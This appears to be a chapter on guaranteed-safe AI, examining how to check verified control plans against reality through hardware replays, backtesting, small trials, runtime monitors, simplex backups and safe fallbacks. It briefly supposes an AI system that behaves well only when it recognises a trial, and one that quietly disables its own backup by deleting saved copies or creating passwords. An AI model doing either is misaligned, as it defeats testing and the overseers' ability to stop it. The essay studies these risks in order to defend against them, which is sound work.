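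## What can stand in for a trial on the real system?

In a *hardware replay*, control engineers take a plan that passed verification, or a failure found in the model, and run it on the real machine to see whether the machine behaves as predicted. Nobody can run such a trial for many of the things people might want a general AI system to do, so it matters what engineers learn from replays and how much of it they could learn in other ways.

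### What replays have found

A replay shows whether a failure in the model also happens in reality. Engineers can also use the recordings to measure the model's error along the runs that matter and to repair the model.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did all of this with a self-driving car. They simulated the car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. They picked seven cases, took a real car and a pedestrian dummy to a test track in California, and drove each case several times:

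| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Comfortably safe | 5 | 0 |

The simulator was good at finding cases worth testing but much worse at predicting what would happen in a particular run. In the unsafe run from the second row, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, although the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres. When another case from that row was driven five times, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres.

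Some of this gap arises because a track crew can't reproduce the planned timings exactly. To separate that from errors in the simulator, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings recorded on the track. They computed the largest mismatch between the real and simulated paths, counting a metre of distance or a second of delay as one unit. The averages for the four runs were between 5 and 11. A proven limit on this mismatch could extend a guarantee about the simulator to the road, but even a mismatch of 5 is too large to be useful when the safety limit is 2.5 metres. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator isn't accurate enough for guarantees.

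The recordings also showed why the car failed. Its software missed the dummy for at least a second before the collision. In four of the other five unsafe runs, the software kept switching between yielding and overtaking. To get this information, eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half day driving about 25 runs.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, started from a proof. Their car was a small racing model with a neural network that steers it along a corridor and around a corner, using distances measured by laser. They trained 12 controllers that use 21 laser beams each, and tried to prove that for seven seconds the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls. The verification tool finished the proof for seven of them. They then drove every controller ten times in a real corridor with most of its reflective surfaces covered, and ten times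 in the corridor as it was. Adding up their results gives:

| Controllers | Safe runs, reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a finished proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

I think Ivanov and colleagues' numbers show that the fit between the corridor and the model made a much bigger difference to safety than verification did. With the surfaces covered, which made the corridor more like the model, the controllers without a proof did just as well as the verified ones. (They may be equally safe in the model, since the verification tool crashed or ran out of time on them and didn't find a failure.) In the unmodified corridor, one of the verified controllers crashed in all ten runs. Ivanov and colleagues read the results differently and say that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the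 corridor resembles the model.

The proof assumed that each laser beam measures the distance to the nearest wall. But a beam that hits a reflective surface can bounce away, and the sensor then reports open space. After the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues removed five beams around the corner in their simulation and saw similar failures, with the worst controller safe in only 24% of simulated runs. From this they learned how to improve the model, but they still couldn't train a controller that copes with the missing beams.

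Neither of these plant models was a neural network. Fremont and colleagues used a hand-built simulator, and Ivanov and colleagues used a few equations for the car's motion and the geometry of the walls. Hardware tests of plans verified with a neural plant model seem to be very rare, but there are two clear examples.

Chung, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Reach-Avoid for Black-Box Systems through Narrow Gaps via Neural Network Reachability*, had a model car drift sideways into a parking space between two other cars. They recorded 60 drifts with different target speeds and positions, and trained a small network to predict the whole path from those two numbers. They enlarged the predictions by the largest error they had measured, searched for a drift that would fit into the space, and ran it ten times. The car's path varied considerably, but it parked without a collision every time.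 This is encouraging, although ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). Chung and colleagues also assume, without proof, that no error will exceed the largest in their sample.

In the other example, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026), a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block to a target and recomputes its plan and the reachable set about ten times a second. Shen and Chou call the hardware evaluation qualitative and report no success rate for it, and their guarantees hold only relative to the learned model. The two tests show that people can use these methods on real machines, but they give little evidence of how often a proof with a neural plant model holds on the real machine.

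### When nobody can run the trial

A replay can't be used if the action does its harm the first time. For example, even a trial release of an engineered microbe puts it into the environment. Other plans are for situations that can't be repeated. If a central bank asks an AI system how to get through a particular banking crisis, the bank can rehearse only the procedures beforehand.

People may also behave differently because they know about the trial. Households on an experimental electricity tariff that ends after three months may run the washing machine at night, but they probably won't buy a battery. A trading firm that tests a strategy on a small scale may reveal it to competitors, who then adapt before the firm uses it at full scale.

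An AI system could recognise a trial as well. Suppose it would cause harm in a share $p$ of real uses, but recognises a share $q$ of trials and behaves well in those. Testers then measure a failure rate of

$$p\,(1-q).$$

If $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 90%, the trials suggest one failure in 1,000 uses when the true rate is one in 100. Running more trials only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. Control engineers have never had to estimate $q$, because a brake behaves the same on a test track whether or not anybody is testing it.

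### Checking against the past

Backtesting compares a model or a plan with records of what has already happened. Testing a model this way is straightforward because one can feed it the recorded inputs and compare its predictions with what followed. Testing a plan is harder because the records show what followed other actions. For example, if a trading plan would have bought a million shares last March, the price record shows only what happened without that order.

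A further problem is that if a world model is based on a language model, its training data may describe the years used to test it. The model can then "predict" a past recession because its training data described it, which is no evidence that it can predict the next one.

Error bounds from past runs normally apply only to the controller that produced those runs, but there is a partial exception. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, separate the effect of a controller's actions from everything else that moves the system. Suppose a machine follows

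$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance, and that the model has the right $A$ and $B$. Start the model in the recorded state and give it the recorded actions. The actions then cancel when one subtracts the prediction from the record, which leaves an error of

$$e_{t+1} = A e_t + w_t.$$

The error doesn't depend on what the controller did, so engineers can measure it under one controller and use the measurement for another. They still have to compute the reachable set for every action the new controller may take and enlarge it by the measured error. For 95% coverage at 95% confidence, 59 recorded runs are enough, however many steps each has. When Huang and colleagues changed both the starting states and the controller in experiments on two small systems, average coverage stayed above 99%.

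This works as long as the model is accurate and the disturbances don't depend on the controller's actions. A gust of wind, for example, doesn't depend on how a drone steers. But when an AI system writes to customers, most of what the model can't predict is how they respond to the message, so $w_t$ depends on $u_t$ and the cancellation fails.

### Starting small

A small trial limits the damage, but it won't show an effect that appears only above a certain size. The Millennium Bridge swayed out of control only when there were enough walkers on it to cancel its damping. Suppose that takes 160 people. Engineers who send 40 people across and then 80 will see harmless swaying both times, and might conclude that the bridge is safe.

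They would learn more by nudging the deck and measuring how quickly the sway dies away. With 40 walkers the bridge has 75% of its damping left and with 80 it has 50%, so a straight line through the two points reaches zero at 160 walkers. A small trial can therefore reveal the risk of a large-scale failure if people measure the right quantity. That quantity is in the textbooks for a bridge, but for an AI system that gives thousands of firms the same pricing advice, someone would first have to work out what corresponds to damping.

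People can also keep the deployment short. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI system for a limited period, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved the next period. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann argues that even guarantees over short periods would be very useful. The earlier example, in which errors grow by 10% per step, supports this. The error bound was 11.6 after 50 steps, but it is only 0.06 after five. If the system measures the state again at that point, the bound for the next five steps starts afresh.

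But a chain of short guarantees can still lead to a disaster. Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 45 metres away, and a verifier checks once a second whether the car will hit anything in the next second. The verifier approves the first second and then the next, which leaves the car 5 metres from the lorry when it needs 25 metres to stop.

The verifier should instead check that every period ends in a state from which the car can still stop. It would then approve the first second, which ends exactly 25 metres from the lorry, and make the car brake after that. The corresponding condition for an AI system in an organisation is that people can still take back the work. This condition can fail gradually, even if each renewal of the arrangement looks as safe as the one before. A hospital that lets an AI system schedule its operating theatres for a month can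 easily return to its old procedure, but after three years the staff who knew that procedure may have left.

### Monitors and backup controllers

If engineers can't try a plan in advance, they can watch it while it runs and be ready to intervene. The usual design is the simplex architecture. An unverified advanced controller runs the machine, and a switch hands control to a simpler backup controller before the machine reaches a state the backup can't handle. Traditionally, engineers prove in advance which states the backup can handle.

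That proof is again about a model, so something has to check the model during operation. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the necessary checks from the safety proof itself. Their example is a tank that must never overflow. Let $x$ be the amount of water in it, $m$ its capacity and $\Delta$ the longest time between two decisions. The controller may choose any inflow $f$ that can't fill the tank before the next decision:

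$$f \le \frac{m-x}{\Delta}.$$

Before the valve moves, the monitor checks that the chosen inflow is within this limit. At the next decision, a time $t$ later, it checks that the tank contains $x + ft$, as the model predicts. If either check fails, a fallback action takes over.

The check on the inflow can prevent an overflow, but the check on the water level may come too late. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain that a monitor can replace a bad command before it has any physical effect, but can detect a wrong model only from physical effects that have already occurred. Suppose a 100-litre tank contains 95 litres, and the controller decides every ten seconds. It may choose an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, which would just fill the tank by the next decision. If a faulty valve lets in 0.8 litres per second instead,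 the tank will have overflowed by 3 litres when the water level is next checked.

A safety margin solves this if the valve's error has a known limit. If the real inflow is never more than 0.3 litres per second above the chosen one, the controller can choose 0.2 and the tank won't overflow. No guarantee is possible without such a limit, according to the 2016 paper.

With a monitor, we therefore still need an error bound, but it is much easier to establish. The bound has to hold only until the backup takes over and while the backup is in control, which may involve just one simple manoeuvre. Without a monitor, the bound would have to cover everything the advanced controller might do.

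The monitors in ModelPlex check more than a classic simplex switch does. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), they check compliance with the whole model as well as the safety of the control choices, and they come with proofs of their own correctness. The approach is also useful before anyone builds hardware. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), Prebet, Teuber and Platzer proved that, in their model, a car in a single lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. When they applied the model to a neural controller and the simulator supplied with it, they found numerous counterexamples and discovered that the simulator didn't match its own specification.

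A monitor can also help choose between models. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer start with several candidate models. The system takes only actions that are safe in every candidate, and drops a candidate when observations contradict it. A car could start with models of a dry, a wet and an icy road and drive slowly until it has ruled out ice. As with the method of Bengio and colleagues, the safety guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is right.

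### How much warning is enough?

A backup helps only if it takes over in time. Let $t_{\text{detect}}$ be the time from the start of a deviation to the alarm, and $t_{\text{switch}}$ the time the backup needs to take control. Let $t_{\text{last}}$ be the time from the start of the deviation until the system leaves the last state from which the backup can recover. Then

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{switch}} \le t_{\text{last}}.$$

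Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry when its main controller fails. Detecting the failure takes half a second and switching to the backup takes another half, so the car covers 20 metres before it begins to brake. On a dry road it then needs another 25 metres to stop, so the backup prevents a collision if the failure happens at least 45 metres from the lorry.

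On the wet road from the first example, where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 50 metres to stop and the limit is 70. An engineer who calculates $t_{\text{last}}$ with the dry-road model will get it wrong in the situation the monitor is meant to handle. The calculation has to use the worst road on which anyone will drive the car.

A good monitor may also have no useful backup to trigger. In the original wet-road crash, the car's speed after a quarter of a second would have been 1 metre per second higher than predicted, which is easy to detect. But the only backup was to brake, and the car was already braking as hard as it could.

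Earlier evidence would have helped. A car driving at constant speed behaves the same on wet and dry roads, so the model's error doesn't show until the car brakes. If the car brakes hard for half a second while the lorry is still 120 metres away, it should lose 4 metres per second. If it loses only 2, the controller still has plenty of room to slow down. This is a small hardware replay during the real run. An AI system could similarly make a small, reversible change first, such as moving 1% of a network's traffic to a new route and checking the delay before moving the rest.

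For many AI systems, $t_{\text{detect}}$ is the biggest obstacle. A biased system for screening job applications may run for months before anybody has enough cases to notice the bias. By then most of the rejected applicants will have gone elsewhere, so a faster switch wouldn't help them.

The table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind shows when a monitor is good enough. Its contact model has no error bound, so Ammann suggests compensating with a monitor that switches to a backup controller when the real data deviate from the model. The ball touches the racket so briefly that the monitor detects the error only once the ball is already flying in the wrong direction. The backup controller can't save that stroke, but it can play the next ones more cautiously.

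This is fine in table tennis, because a bad stroke only loses a point and the robot gets new evidence every few seconds. If the same arm were catching glass vials of a virus, the first error would already be an accident. Someone also has to use recorded strokes to set how large a deviation the monitor should count. That again requires estimating the model's normal error, though an average-case bound may be enough.

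### Backups that nobody has verified in advance

A simple backup is easy to verify for a car but may not exist for a more complicated task. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore replace the advance proof with checks during operation. The idea is that the system always has a complete escape plan in reserve:

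1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan for getting to safety from the state to which that command would lead.
3. A checker works out whether the command followed by the plan is safe in the model.
4. If it is, the machine carries out the command and stores the new plan. If it isn't, the machine carries out the plan it stored earlier.

The backup doesn't need to propose a good plan every time, because the checker will reject a bad one and the old plan is still available. In one of their two case studies, Mehmood and colleagues proved that F-16 aircraft flying in groups don't collide, even though the neural networks in the study sometimes give unsafe commands.

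This is attractive for guaranteed safe AI, where the backup might be an older AI that people trust more but can't verify either. Ammann points out that the advanced system then needs approval for only a couple of steps at a time, and that it's enough to show the backup can recover. People therefore have to know what recovery means, but not everything that makes a long plan safe. The checker still relies on the model, and if the model is wrong about the stored escape plan, that plan may fail just when the system needs it.

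### What would a safe fallback be?

For a car, the answer is usually to stop. Many AI systems would act in places where stopping is itself a risky action.

If an AI system that trades in financial markets stops, its owner is left with whatever it has bought, and prices keep moving. Selling everything at once could push prices down and cause the loss it was meant to prevent. A better backup would cancel all open orders and sell slowly, but that works only if the holdings are small enough. For the backup to sell everything within a day without accounting for more than a tenth of the trading, the system must never hold more than a tenth of a normal day's volume. A verifier could easily enforce this limit, though in a crisis there may be far fewer buyers than on a normal day.

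In a chemistry laboratory, cutting the power can be the worst response, because a reaction that gives off heat will continue after the cooling has stopped. The backup should stop adding chemicals but keep cooling and stirring. Chemists can make the backup more reliable by adding an ingredient slowly, so that the vessel never contains enough unreacted material to overheat dangerously, even if the cooling fails. The AI system could then choose among many recipes, as long as it adds ingredients slowly enough for the backup to work. Stopping safely is harder in biology, because a culture keeps growing after the robot has stopped, and a sealed room helps only if nothing has left it.

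In a computer network, the backup could revoke the AI system's passwords, stop its programs and restore the last saved copy of every machine. This would undo most changes inside the network, but it wouldn't bring back data the system had already sent elsewhere. Shutting down a hospital's network to contain an AI system could also harm patients, so the backup for such a network may have to be a smaller, separate network that runs the essential services.

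The AI system might also damage the backup. For example, one that administers a network may have permission to delete the saved copies or create new passwords, and either action may cause no visible deviation at first. The model should therefore include the state of the backup, and the verifier should reject any action that would make it unavailable. Car makers don't give the main controller a way to cut the brake lines, but a network administrator's account can disable the backup in many ways unless people remove those permissions beforehand.
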